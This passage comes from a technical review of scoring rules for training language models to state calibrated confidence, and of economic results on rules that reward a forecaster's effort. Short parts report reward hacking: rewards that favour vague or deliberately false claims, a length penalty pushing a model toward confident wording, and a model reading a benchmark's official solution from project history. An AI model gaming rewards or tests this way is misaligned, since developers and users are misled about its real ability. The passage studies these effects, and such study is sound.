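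A developer can instead reward informativeness, but the effect depends on the form of the reward. A fixed bonus for naming a year preserves the incentive to report confidence honestly, because the bonus doesn't depend on q. But it also rewards invented years. With a bonus of 0.7, a year with almost no chance of being right earns about 0.7 on average, more than the 0.25 that RLCR gives for a decade with a 50% chance.

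Giving the bonus only for right answers avoids this. A right year then earns s instead of 1, and the Brier penalty stays the same. The expected reward for an honest year answer is sp − p(1 − p), and reporting the true confidence is still the best strategy. In the example, the year beats the decade only if s is above about 2.6. The rule stays proper however large s is, so the developer has to decide how much precision is worth. But s should be at least 1, because otherwise a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 can beat an honest attempt.

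A bonus for sounding decisive breaks propriety. If the reward adds λq to the negative Brier score, the best report is p + λ/2, capped at 1. With λ = 0.2, the model's best report overstates its confidence by 0.1.

Vagueness can also be the right response to weak evidence. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) makes uncertain claims in long text less specific and keeps the rest, using a threshold to control the trade-off between detail and reliability. Prompting alone seems a poor way to achieve this. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), a model told to make claims less specific to a given degree tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever the degree. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model on examples that omit only as much low-confidence material as is needed to reach a requested level of accuracy. When asked for complete accuracy, the trained model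 produced only verified facts in 23.6% of its outputs, while the untrained baselines did so in none.

Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of such methods. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness can make a weak system appear trustworthy, and recommends reporting both how much specificity the output retains and how much of the output the evidence supports.

When the score applies to a whole distribution over years, the model doesn't have to choose between answering with a year and answering with a decade. It can put 0.4 on 1943, 0.5 on the rest of the decade and 0.1 elsewhere. If it instead spread the 0.9 evenly over all ten years of the decade, its expected log score would be about 0.36 lower. The score therefore rewards information about the year without requiring a single answer.

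### Spreading probability over several answers

When the options are known in advance, a model can assign a probability to each, and a standard output layer makes them sum to 1. A reward equal to correctness minus the stated probability trains the whole distribution. Gan and colleagues compared this reward with supervised training in three pairs of runs. Accuracy was similar, between 71% and 73%, and the ECE was lower with the reward in each pair (0.093 vs. 0.099, 0.071 vs. 0.100, and 0.064 vs. 0.079).

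Open questions have no such list, so the model has to propose the candidates itself. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Qwen3-8B reasons once and then writes three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty:

Σ c_i − (1/K) Σ (q_i − c_i)²

Here K is the number of answers, c_i is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q_i is its stated confidence. If the model states its confidences honestly, an answer with probability p of being right adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the reward on average, which increases with p. The best policy is therefore to list the K most likely answers and state the true probability of each. Repeating an answer cancels the whole reward. On questions with only one right answer, if the confidences sum to more than 1, the model loses only a separate reward for following the required format.

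The experiments covered medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, and short programming tasks (MBPP). The first figure in each table cell is for a model trained with ordinary RLCR, which had to generate three separate responses to produce a set. The second is for the multi-answer version.

| Dataset | Right answers per set | Accuracy of first answer | ECE of first answer | Tokens per set |
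|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65, 0.77 | 55%, 43% | 0.02, 0.01 | 1,378, 510 |
| HotpotQA | 0.22, 0.27 | 17%, 19% | 0.13, 0.31 | 1,782, 622 |
| MBPP | 0.89, 1.38 | 27%, 48% | 0.53, 0.37 | 518, 251 |

The multi-answer model found more right answers with less than half the text. Separate responses often repeat the same answer and much of the same reasoning. On medical diagnosis, however, the multi-answer model's first answer was right less often. A doctor who wants a list of conditions to test for may accept that, but a user who reads only the first answer would not.

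Calibration became much worse on HotpotQA. The researchers found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, even though the right answer was among the three only 27% of the time. The ECE for the set as a whole was 0.44, so if all of that error was overconfidence, the average sum was about 0.71. The reward doesn't favour this, since each confidence has its own Brier penalty and calibrated confidences would sum to 0.27 on average. However, training did not sample enough lower sums to overcome the tendency.

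Ordinary RLCR has the opposite weakness, because it scores each response without comparing it with others. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence in each distinct answer and added up the averages. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. RLCR's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, although they stayed closer to 1 than the totals from training with a correctness reward. A model could therefore be confident in one answer and, on a second attempt, equally confident in a contradictory one.

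This can happen even when the model is calibrated in the usual sense. Suppose that on every question a model gives the right answer in 70% of its responses and the same wrong answer in the other 30%, and always states a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is zero because 70% of its responses are right, but its confidences in the two answers sum to 1.4. A user who samples the model only once can't detect the contradiction.

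Confidence varied less when the answer stayed the same. When Damani and colleagues generated several analyses of one fixed answer, the resulting confidences were similar for most questions, so averaging them improved calibration only modestly. Using confidence to weight votes among different responses was more useful, and gave higher accuracy than counting every response equally.

### Confidence in long text

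A long answer contains many claims, so a single confidence rating for the whole text is not very useful. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During GRPO training, a frozen copy of the original model checked the sentences against retrieved evidence. The reward was a log-based score averaged over the sentences, plus a small bonus for factual accuracy.

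When Llama-3-8B wrote about subjects drawn from real chatbot conversations, its calibration error fell from 0.151 after supervised training to 0.082 after GRPO. On biographies it fell from 0.261 to 0.111. The improvement does not depend on writing safer sentences, because the error also fell when the model scored sentences from a fixed text. In that test, it fell from 0.152 to 0.025 on the chatbot subjects and from 0.258 to 0.042 on biographies.

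The published code raises the size of each log-based score to the power 1.5, which makes the rule slightly improper. For a sentence with a 70% chance of being true, the best report is about 0.72, so on a scale with steps of 0.1, reporting 0.7 still scores best. The incentive to change the content is larger, because the reward favours safer sentences. A certainly true sentence with full confidence earns about 33.1, a deliberately false one with a confidence of 0 earns about 31.6, and an honest sentence with a 70% chance of being true earns about 28.6. Because the reward is an average, leaving out an uncertain detail can also raise it.

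Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that the model had exploited the reward and found none. Its outputs stayed close to those of the models without reinforcement learning in length, factual accuracy, variety of content and range of vocabulary. The researchers did not measure specificity directly, but a large shift towards vague, safe claims should have raised factual accuracy.

An earlier approach scores text by what a reader learns from it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. The text can express doubt in percentages or in phrases such as "I am fairly sure". To train Llama 2 7B this way, they took trivia questions with known answers and turned each into a request for a paragraph on its topic. The model wrote the paragraph without seeing the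 question. A second model, standing in for the reader, extracted possible answers to the question from the paragraph and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

The simulated reader's probabilities didn't have to sum to 1, so a reader could have got a perfect score by giving every answer a probability of 1. Band and colleagues therefore subtracted λ times the gap between the sum and 1, with λ above 1. Raising every probability by a small fraction δ then adds about δ to the log score but λδ to the penalty, which lowers the total.

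The trained model produced much better-calibrated forecasts than one trained only for factual accuracy, and was at least as accurate. This held on trivia questions with both human and simulated readers, and on science questions with simulated readers. The readers were told to ignore their own knowledge. Many of the model's expressions of doubt were percentages, so the results provide less evidence about how people interpret vaguer phrases.

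Scoring the reader's forecast also discourages vagueness, but only about the subject of the question. If the answer is a year and the text gives only the decade, the reader has to divide the probability among ten years, which lowers the score. Vagueness in the rest of the paragraph doesn't affect the score, because training uses only one question per paragraph.

The biographies the models wrote in a later test do show some vagueness. Band and colleagues checked every claim and were surprised that their model, even before training with the scoring-rule reward, was more accurate than the one trained for factual accuracy. They attribute this to its higher proportion of less precise claims. In their example, a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model trained for accuracy gives five specific years, some of them wrong, while the fully trained calibrated model gives none.

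## Scoring rules designed to draw the most effort from a forecaster

A proper rule makes honest reporting the best strategy, and it also rewards a forecaster for learning more. The size of the reward for learning depends on V, the curve of honest scores. Economists have studied which rule makes this reward largest when learning takes effort, such as a day of research or, for a language model, extra computation. The answer depends on whether the forecaster can learn once or many times, and on what the designer knows in advance.

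### What learning earns, and why scores need a limit

Suppose a forecaster starts with a prior probability μ that an event will happen. By paying a cost, they see some evidence and move to a new probability r, their posterior. They can't predict which way the evidence will point, so the possible values of r average out to μ. Before subtracting the cost, the gain from learning is

E[V(r)] − V(μ),

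where E denotes the average over the possible posteriors. The forecaster makes the effort if this gain exceeds the cost. If V is a straight line, the gain is zero.

Doubling every score doubles the gain, so there is no best rule unless scores are bounded. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, require every score to lie between 0 and 1 and look for the rule with the largest gain. They maximise the gain rather than the score because a rule that gives everyone 0.99 has a high average score but provides no reason to learn. The rule with the largest gain also suits a designer who doesn't know the forecaster's cost of effort, because no other allowed rule makes effort worthwhile at a higher cost.

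Other limits lead to other rules. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, require only that an honest forecaster's expected score lie between 0 and 1, which allows the log score even though its penalties are unbounded. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, fix the average reward of a perfectly informed forecaster. They credit Kent Osband as the first to study scoring rules as a motive for learning. Osband assumed that each additional unit of precision takes a forecaster the same effort. Under the further restrictions in his 1989 paper, the best rule was quadratic, like the Brier score.

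### A single bet against the prior

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and effort moves the forecast to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Adding 1 to the Brier score puts it between 0 and 1. A forecaster then expects a score of 0.75 without effort and 0.76 with it, a gain of 0.01.

Another rule pays 1 if the outcome that the forecaster rated more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. The forecaster's expected payment is 0.5 without effort and 0.6 with it. The gain is 0.1, so the forecaster would accept a cost of effort ten times as high as under the Brier score.

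The table gives the gain for this case and for two cases with more informative evidence. For the log score, probabilities are clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, as in the experiments of Turtel and colleagues, and the score is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Posteriors 0.4 or 0.6 | Posteriors 0.1 or 0.9 | Posteriors 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bet | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Spherical | 0.014 | 0.198 | 0.293 |
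| Brier | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Log, clipped | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

The log score does worst because it uses most of its range to penalize errors made near certainty.

Li and colleagues proved that no proper rule with scores between 0 and 1 beats the single bet when the prior is 0.5. For any such rule, the proof joins the points on the graph of V at 0, μ and 1 with two straight lines. Because V is convex, its graph lies on or below these lines. Replacing V with the lines therefore leaves the value at μ unchanged and can't lower it at the posteriors, so the gain can't fall. The new scores also stay between 0 and 1. The lowest score for each outcome is the height, at that outcome's end of the graph, of the tangent drawn at the opposite end. Each new line, extended to that end, is at least as high as the old tangent, so the lowest scores can't fall.

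The result is a V-shaped rule with its kink at the prior, and only the sharpness of the kink remains to be chosen. If the slope jumps by D at the kink, the scores on the two lines differ by D(1 − μ) when the event happens and by Dμ when it doesn't. Neither difference can exceed 1, so the largest possible D is 1/max(μ, 1 − μ). The gain is then

E[max(r − μ, 0)] / max(μ, 1 − μ).

The designer needs to know the prior, but not how informative the evidence will be. Luis Zermeño had already arrived at a V-shaped rule in 2011 with a different objective, which was to find the lowest expected payment that induces a given level of effort when the designer knows what that effort costs.

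For a prior of 0.8, the best rule offers two bets. A report above 0.8 earns 0.25 if the event happens, and a report below 0.8 earns 1 if it doesn't. An uninformed forecaster expects 0.2 from either bet. If effort moves the forecast to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, the better bet has an expected reward of 0.3 or 0.225, respectively. The average is 0.2625, so effort raises the expected reward by 0.0625.

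Li and colleagues developed the theory for classes in which students mark each other's work. If 80% of submissions meet some criterion, a student can agree with the teacher most of the time without reading anything. The unequal bets give a larger reward for spotting failures, which are rarer.

Classwork is usually graded on several criteria, and averaging separate scores for them can lose most of the incentive for effort. Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no questions with priors of 0.5, and effort reveals each answer with a probability of one in ten. Under the average of ten V-shaped scores, effort raises the expected score by 0.05. If the forecaster instead chooses, after learning, which one question counts, the gain is about 0.33, because effort reveals at least one answer about 65% of the time. Li and colleagues proved that the best rule of this kind always achieves at least one-eighth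 of the largest possible gain.

### When the designer does not know the prior

The gain from effort under a V-shaped rule depends heavily on where the kink is. In the example with a prior of 0.5 and posteriors of 0.4 or 0.6, moving the kink to 0.55 reduces the gain from 0.1 to about 0.045. Moving it to 0.6 reduces the gain to zero, because the forecaster can then do no better than make the same bet regardless of the evidence. Li and colleagues proved that an error of ε in the designer's estimate of the prior lowers the gain by at most 3ε. This bound is reassuring when effort reveals a great deal, but less so when the whole gain is 0.1.

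The Brier score's gain is the variance of the posterior, so evidence that shifts the forecast by 0.1 in either direction gives a gain of 0.01 whatever the prior. If the best V-shaped rule has a gain of c, the Brier score has a gain of at least c². Li and colleagues also proved that no single rule can guarantee more than 32c² in every situation where the best gain is c. The Brier score's guarantee is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible for a rule that ignores the prior.

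The factor of 32 is a loose guarantee. For c = 0.1 it allows a gain of 0.32, but no rule can exceed 0.1 in those situations. The Brier score compares better if the designer knows only the size of the shift. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the curvature weight w can total at most 2 over the scale from 0 to 1. If the scale is divided into five intervals of width 0.2, at least one has a weight of at most 0.4. A forecaster whose prior is at the midpoint of that interval gains at most ½ × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02 from evidence that moves the forecast up or down by 0.1. So no rule can guarantee more than 0.02, and the Brier score guarantees half of that.

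Chen and Yu obtained an exact result for evidence that shifts the forecast only slightly, as a new observation does when the forecaster already has many. The gain is then about half the curvature weight at the current forecast times the variance of the shift. A designer who doesn't know what the forecast will be wants to make the smallest weight across all forecasts as large as possible. If V stays between 0 and 1, that smallest weight can't exceed 8. A quadratic rule has a weight of 8 everywhere, so under these assumptions it is the best smooth rule for the worst case.

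### The missing number

Like the single-threshold rules of Buja and colleagues, the V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper. In an example from *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), a forecaster who believes 0.75 earns the same by reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9 when the kink is at 0.5. The rule that draws the most effort therefore gives the forecaster no incentive to state an accurate probability, and the designer can be sure only of which side of the prior the forecaster favours.

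Li and colleagues answer that mixing in a little of any strictly proper rule restores the strict incentive to report honestly, with almost no loss of effort. In the first example, a mixture of 95% V-shaped rule and 5% Brier score gives a gain of 0.0955 instead of 0.1. The mixture is enough to get honest reports from a forecaster who responds to every advantage, however small. But a forecaster who believes 0.6 and reports 0.9 loses only 0.0045, compared with 0.09 under the Brier score alone. If scores are noisy or forecasters are careless, the designer may need a much larger share of the strictly proper rule to get accurate reports.

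A single bet does have the advantage that it can stay proper when forecasters dislike risk. Liu and Saona consider a quadratic rule that pays up to 100. A forecaster who believes 0.75 and reports it gets either 93.75 or 43.75, an average of 81.25, while a report of 0.5 gets 75 for certain. A sufficiently cautious forecaster would report 0.5. If a bet instead offers the same two prizes on either side, even a cautious forecaster picks the likelier side, because it always gives the better chance of the larger prize. Liu and Saona proved that, apart from rules that essentially ignore the report, only a bet of this kind with its kink at 0.5 remains proper for every degree of risk aversion.

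For other priors, the designer has to know how risk-averse the forecaster is. In Liu and Saona's model, there is still a best rule with one pair of payments on each side of the prior, but the size of those payments depends on the forecaster's risk aversion.

### Buying coin flips

The V-shaped rule is best when the forecaster decides only once whether to learn. A forecaster who can keep learning may stop too soon under it, because more evidence raises the expected reward only if it might change the bet. Neyman and colleagues study repeated learning with a coin whose probability p of landing heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The forecaster can flip the coin as often as they like today, paying c per flip, and then states the probability that a single flip tomorrow will land heads. The forecast is scored against tomorrow's flip. Weather forecasters face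 a similar choice when they decide how many simulations to run from slightly different starting conditions, since each run takes computing time and the share of runs with rain gives the forecast.

After n flips with k heads, the forecaster's probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so one flip moves it from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3. Under a V-shaped rule with its kink at 1/2, a second flip can bring the forecast back to 1/2 but not past it, so the second flip alone doesn't raise the expected score. A forecaster who plans several flips ahead might continue, but would still stop once the forecast was unlikely to cross 1/2 again.

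Under a smooth rule, every flip earns something. Let q be the current forecast. Heads raises it by (1 − q)/(n + 3) and tails lowers it by q/(n + 3), so the variance of the shift is q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². Half the curvature weight times this variance gives the approximate gain from one more flip:

q(1 − q) w(q) / (2n²).

Here n replaces n + 3, which makes little difference after many flips. By then q is also close to p. The forecaster stops when the gain falls to the price c, which happens after about

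n = √( p(1 − p) w(p) / (2c) )

flips. The variance of a forecast based on n flips is p(1 − p)/n. Substituting for n gives a typical error of

( 2c p(1 − p) / w(p) )^(1/4).

More curvature at p therefore leads to more flips and a smaller error there, but the error shrinks slowly because of the fourth root. To halve it, the designer has to multiply all the scores by 16, or the price of a flip has to fall to a sixteenth of its original value.

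This derivation assumes that the forecaster considers only one flip at a time. Neyman and colleagues proved that planning ahead adds a negligible share of flips as the price approaches zero. Their main theorem states that, in the same limit, the average absolute error divided by c^(1/4) approaches √(2/π) × 2^(1/4) times the incentivization index,

Ind = ∫₀¹ ( x(1 − x) / w(x) )^(1/4) dx.

A lower index means a smaller error. The theorem requires technical conditions, including that the curvature weight stay above some positive number, which excludes V-shaped rules. Simulations with higher prices gave qualitatively the same results.

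Larger scores always lower the index, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues normalise each rule so that a forecaster who reports 1/2 earns 0 and one who knows p exactly earns 1 on average over all coins:

V(1/2) = 0 and ∫₀¹ V(x) dx = 1.

The Brier score then has a weight of 24 everywhere, and the log score has a weight of about 5.18/(x(1 − x)). The next table shows the results of the approximate formulas for a price of 0.0001 per flip. Each cell gives the number of flips, then the typical error.

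| True probability of heads | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 173, 0.038 | 161, 0.039 | 184, 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 139, 0.034 | 161, 0.032 | 117, 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 75, 0.025 | 161, 0.017 | 51, 0.030 |

Under the log score, the forecaster chooses to flip every coin the same number of times. The Brier and spherical scores lead them to flip a coin fewer times if its probability of heads is close to 0 or 1.

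The log score is also the best smooth rule in Chen and Yu's worst-case analysis of coin flips, where the goal is to make the least rewarding flip as worthwhile as possible. The gain from the next flip is proportional to q(1 − q) w(q), and the log score is best because it keeps this product the same for every coin.

### Which rule suits which error

Neyman and colleagues minimise the average error over all coins, which leads to a different rule. They also allow for designers who care more about large errors by raising the error to a power ℓ before averaging. This gives the average absolute error when ℓ = 1 and the average squared error when ℓ = 2. As ℓ grows, the largest errors dominate. The index for power ℓ has the exponent ℓ/4 instead of 1/4.

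For each ℓ there is exactly one best smooth rule. Its curvature weight is proportional to

[ x^ℓ (1 − x)^(ℓ − 8) ]^(1/(ℓ + 4))

for x above 1/2, with the mirror image below. For ℓ = 1, the weight grows without limit towards certainty, even faster than that of the log score. Sharp curvature near 0 and 1 raises V over only a narrow range, so it uses up little of the fixed average reward. As ℓ grows, the best weight moves towards the middle of the scale and approaches a multiple of x(1 − x). The typical error is then the same for every coin, which is the way to keep the largest one small.

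None of the familiar rules is exactly optimal, but each comes close for some ℓ. The table shows the best achievable error as a share of each rule's error, after taking the ℓ-th root to make the columns comparable. The hs rule gives a score of −√((1 − x)/x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors even more harshly than the log score does.

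| Rule | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 4 | ℓ = 16 | ℓ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hs | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Log | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.951 |
| Brier | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Spherical | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

The hs rule is nearly optimal for squared error (ℓ = 2), the log score for ℓ near 4, the Brier score for ℓ near 16, and the spherical score for much higher powers. Few designers would choose a power as high as 16, so the log score draws more useful effort than the Brier score for ordinary measures of error.

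The rules differ little in error, but they differ more in the reward needed to reach the same error. Error falls with only the fourth root of the scores, so a designer using the Brier score would have to multiply the scores by about 1.5 to match the best rule's average absolute error. The factor is about 1.13 for the log score and 1.9 for the spherical score.

These comparisons depend on the normalisation, which limits the average reward but not the worst score, so the log and hs rules can impose unlimited penalties. If every score must lie between 0 and 1, neither rule can be used without clipping, and the log score's advantage may disappear, as it did in the single-decision example.

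### Effort spread over time

In the coin model, the forecaster learns something from every flip. Much research is instead a search for one decisive piece of evidence, such as a sign of fraud in a company's accounts. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies a forecaster who spends effort on each period of searching and can stop at any time. Finding nothing is often informative too, since each fruitless search makes fraud less likely if fraud would probably have left traces.

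For a single decision, the best place for the kink is at the current forecast, but here the forecast changes as the forecaster searches, while the rule stays fixed. Suppose the prior probability of fraud is 0.8, each search reduces the reward by 0.03, and each search has a 20% chance of finding proof if there is fraud. The rule gives a reward of 1 for correctly reporting "no fraud" and a smaller reward b for correctly reporting "fraud", so the kink is at a fraud probability of 1/(1 + b).

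| Payment b for correctly reporting fraud | Position of the kink | Searches before giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.38 | 0.72 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

An analyst who stopped after several fruitless searches would report "no fraud". Another search is worthwhile only because it might find proof and earn b, so a larger b prolongs the search. But a larger b also makes it more attractive to report "fraud" without searching. At b = 0.5 that report is worth 0.4, while the best search plan earns about 0.39 after costs, so the analyst never begins. The designer therefore has to choose a kink that keeps the analyst searching without removing the reason to start. In this example, moving the kink from the prior to 0.72 nearly doubles the maximum length of the search.

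Li and Libgober proved that a V-shaped rule is still best whenever the evidence is conclusive, although its kink need not be at the prior. If finding nothing is uninformative, the forecast doesn't change while the forecaster finds nothing, so the kink should stay at the prior. If there is only one kind of evidence and it is inconclusive, a fixed scoring rule can still draw the most effort, but it may need more than two options, including one that gives some reward even when the forecaster is wrong.

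A fixed scoring rule can fail to draw the most effort when inconclusive evidence may point in either direction and the forecast drifts slowly. The designer may then get more effort by making payments depend on when the forecaster reports, with some rewards falling over time. In one computed example with ten periods, such a scheme kept the forecaster working to the end at effort costs of up to 0.049 per period, compared with about 0.041 under the best fixed rule.

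## Whether the effort results carry over to inference computation

Economists model a forecaster who gathers evidence until the effort of gathering more would outweigh the gain in expected score. A language model similarly uses computation for every token of reasoning before it answers. The comparison works well when a model samples several chains of reasoning, but less well for ordinary training, where the reward often ignores the number of tokens.

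### Reasoning chains as coin flips

A model can write n separate chains of reasoning for one question and count how many end in the same answer. Each chain is like a flip in the coin model of Neyman and colleagues, since it uses computation and adds some evidence. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment, agreement among chains predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.821. A model can also gather evidence within a single long chain. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked one model's confidence while it reasoned about a history question. The confidence rose when the model verified its answer, fell when it considered another name, and rose again when it rejected that name.

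This is the best case for applying the theory, but the formula for the number of flips needs a correction. Agreement shows how often the model repeats an answer, while the score depends on whether the answer is right. Let a be the long-run share of chains that give the most common answer, and let h(a) be the chance that such an answer is right. Another chain shifts the forecast by h′(a) times as much as a coin flip would, so at a price of c per chain the number worth buying is about

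n = h′(a) √( a(1 − a) w(h(a)) / (2c) ).

If h(a) = a, this is the original coin formula. If a model often repeats its errors, h is nearly flat at high agreement, so more chains add almost nothing. The formula also assumes that chains only test an existing answer, as flips test a coin without changing it, but a new chain may find a better answer.

### Solving effort and checking effort

Solving effort raises the chance of a right answer, while checking effort gives evidence about whether the answer already found is right. V(p) is the expected reward for honestly reporting a probability p of being right. Solving that raises the success probability from p₁ to p₂ adds V(p₂) − V(p₁) to the expected reward. Checking that moves a prior of μ to a posterior of r adds E[V(r)] − V(μ).

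Under a correctness reward, V(p) = p. Checking doesn't raise the expected reward unless the model changes its answer, because the posteriors average to the prior. Under RLCR, V(p) = p², so checking raises the expected reward by the variance of the posterior. The table adds the equal-weight reward and an abstention reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The table's figures are predictions derived from V, not experimental results, and they assume that the model reports its confidence honestly.

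| Reward | Solving, 0.1 to 0.2 | Solving, 0.8 to 0.9 | Checking, 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 | Checking, 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Equal weight on all exams | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Abstention at 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

RLCR multiplies the correctness reward's gain from solving by p₁ + p₂, so it gives a weaker incentive to solve than the correctness reward does on hard questions and a stronger one on questions the model already tends to get right.

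Checking has value under a correctness reward if the model can act on what it finds. Suppose a check moves an answer's probability of being right from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. If it falls to 0.1, the model can switch to another answer that has a 0.4 chance of being right. The average success probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The prediction of zero applies only when the model keeps its answer whatever the check finds.

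### What happens when tokens have a price

Turtel and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and Damani and colleagues allowed up to 1,536 on HotpotQA and 4,096 on mathematics. Neither reward penalized length within those limits. In the coin formula, the number of flips grows without limit under any smooth scoring rule as the price of a flip falls to zero, so the theory doesn't rank scoring rules when longer responses aren't penalized.

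Some developers do penalise length, often to create the effort settings that users can select. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. Inkling's developers gave the model an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalised each token. Kimi K3's developers penalised responses that exceeded a token budget for the problem. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained specialist models with different length penalties, then distilled them into one model.

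If a trainer subtracts a penalty c for each token, reporting its confidence honestly still maximizes the model's expected reward, because the penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The model should keep reasoning until V′(p) times the increase in p from one more token falls to c. V′(p) is 1 under a correctness reward and 2p under RLCR.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, provide curves that put numbers on this. They fitted a model's accuracy after x tokens as

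M (1 − e^(−k(x − b))),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach, k is the speed of improvement and b is the number of tokens it needs before it gets anything right. For Llama-3.2-3B, M was 82% on the MATH problems and 40% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, while k was about 0.0047 on both. Their price for this model corresponds to 0.0002 per token when a right answer is worth 1. Treating all questions in a test as equally hard, the best response lengths at that price are:

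| Test | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 804 tokens | 901 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro | 639 tokens | 556 tokens |

The differences in length are modest, but on the harder test RLCR gives much less incentive to reason at all. At the best length for MMLU-Pro, the RLCR reward averages 0.114 and the length penalty is 0.111, so a slightly higher penalty per token would make it best not to reason. Under the correctness reward, reasoning still gains 0.23 more than it loses to the length penalty. A developer who adds a Brier penalty to a reward that already penalizes length should therefore watch for a model that stops reasoning on hard questions. Doubling the correctness part of the reward would prevent this, since V′(p) would become 1 + 2p, which is never below 1.

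If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the per-token penalty can stop affecting the advantages. When eight responses give the same right answer with the same confidence, their rewards differ only because their lengths differ. After the division, the shortest response gets the same advantage whether the penalty is small or large.

A length penalty can also harm calibration if the reward doesn't score confidence. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against a learned model of human preferences, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a large one. Over four runs at each setting, the penalty shortened responses, but stated confidence rose while accuracy fell on TriviaQA and stayed the same on a multiple-choice test. They concluded that optimisation had shifted from length to confident wording. A proper score would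 discourage that shift, but they did not test one.

### Whether effort is hidden

Economists use scoring rules to motivate effort because they can't observe it. A trainer can count tokens and could reward length directly, but the model could then earn the reward by writing filler. The trainer still has to infer from the result whether the tokens added information.

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, meaning that buyers can't tell how much they needed even after they see the outcome. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes auditing a provider by comparing its responses with those from a lower effort setting. The audit can detect that a provider substituted the lower setting only on problems where the higher setting earns a better average score.

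Sreenivas and Larson's main model concerns this kind of relationship. A client pays an agent a share α of the value of its results, and the agent secretly chooses a language model and a token budget. Beyond the first b tokens, the agent's best budget is

(1/k) ln(α/τ), with τ = c/(Mk),

and below a share of τ it does no reasoning. Tokens thus increase only with the logarithm of the payment. If Llama-3.2-3B were the only model available for MATH, the client would do best to offer a share of √τ, or about 23%. The agent would then use 490 tokens instead of the 804 that maximise total value. Offering more would improve the results but leave the client with too small a share of them.

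A trainer doesn't face this conflict, because it loses nothing by giving a high reward. Its rewards also have no fixed maximum, whereas a grade can't exceed full marks. Multiplying all scores by ten gives the same best policy as dividing the penalty per token by ten, although large rewards can make the optimisation unstable. Economic comparisons of rules with equal ranges or equal average rewards therefore matter less in training. How a rule divides its incentive between hard and easy questions matters more, because rescaling can't change that.

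An agent can also use computation to find the expected answer instead of learning the truth, whereas a coin flip only gives the forecaster evidence about the coin. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, the project history could contain the official solution. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. When they removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

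### Whether the trainer knows the prior

A V-shaped rule works best with its kink at the prior, here the chance, before any further effort, that the answer is right. A trainer can estimate this by sampling short answers to the question and taking the fraction that are right. With 32 answers and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.09. If effort moves the forecast only to 0.4 or 0.6, a kink that is 0.09 too high removes more than nine-tenths of the incentive for effort. The estimate also goes out of date as the model improves.

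The model also needs information about where the kink is. If the trainer sets a different kink for each question and doesn't state it, the model's expected reward is an average over many V-shaped rules. An average over a continuous range of kinks is smooth, which makes honest confidence the best report but weakens the incentive for effort near any particular prior.

Economists have studied ways around this, including Chen and Yu's worst-case rules. Another, listed in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025), is a 2023 method that learns a good rule over repeated rounds without initially knowing the cost or quality of the evidence. Assuming repeated rounds is more natural when training a model than when paying a human expert, although the model's abilities change during training.

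### Whether training finds the best effort

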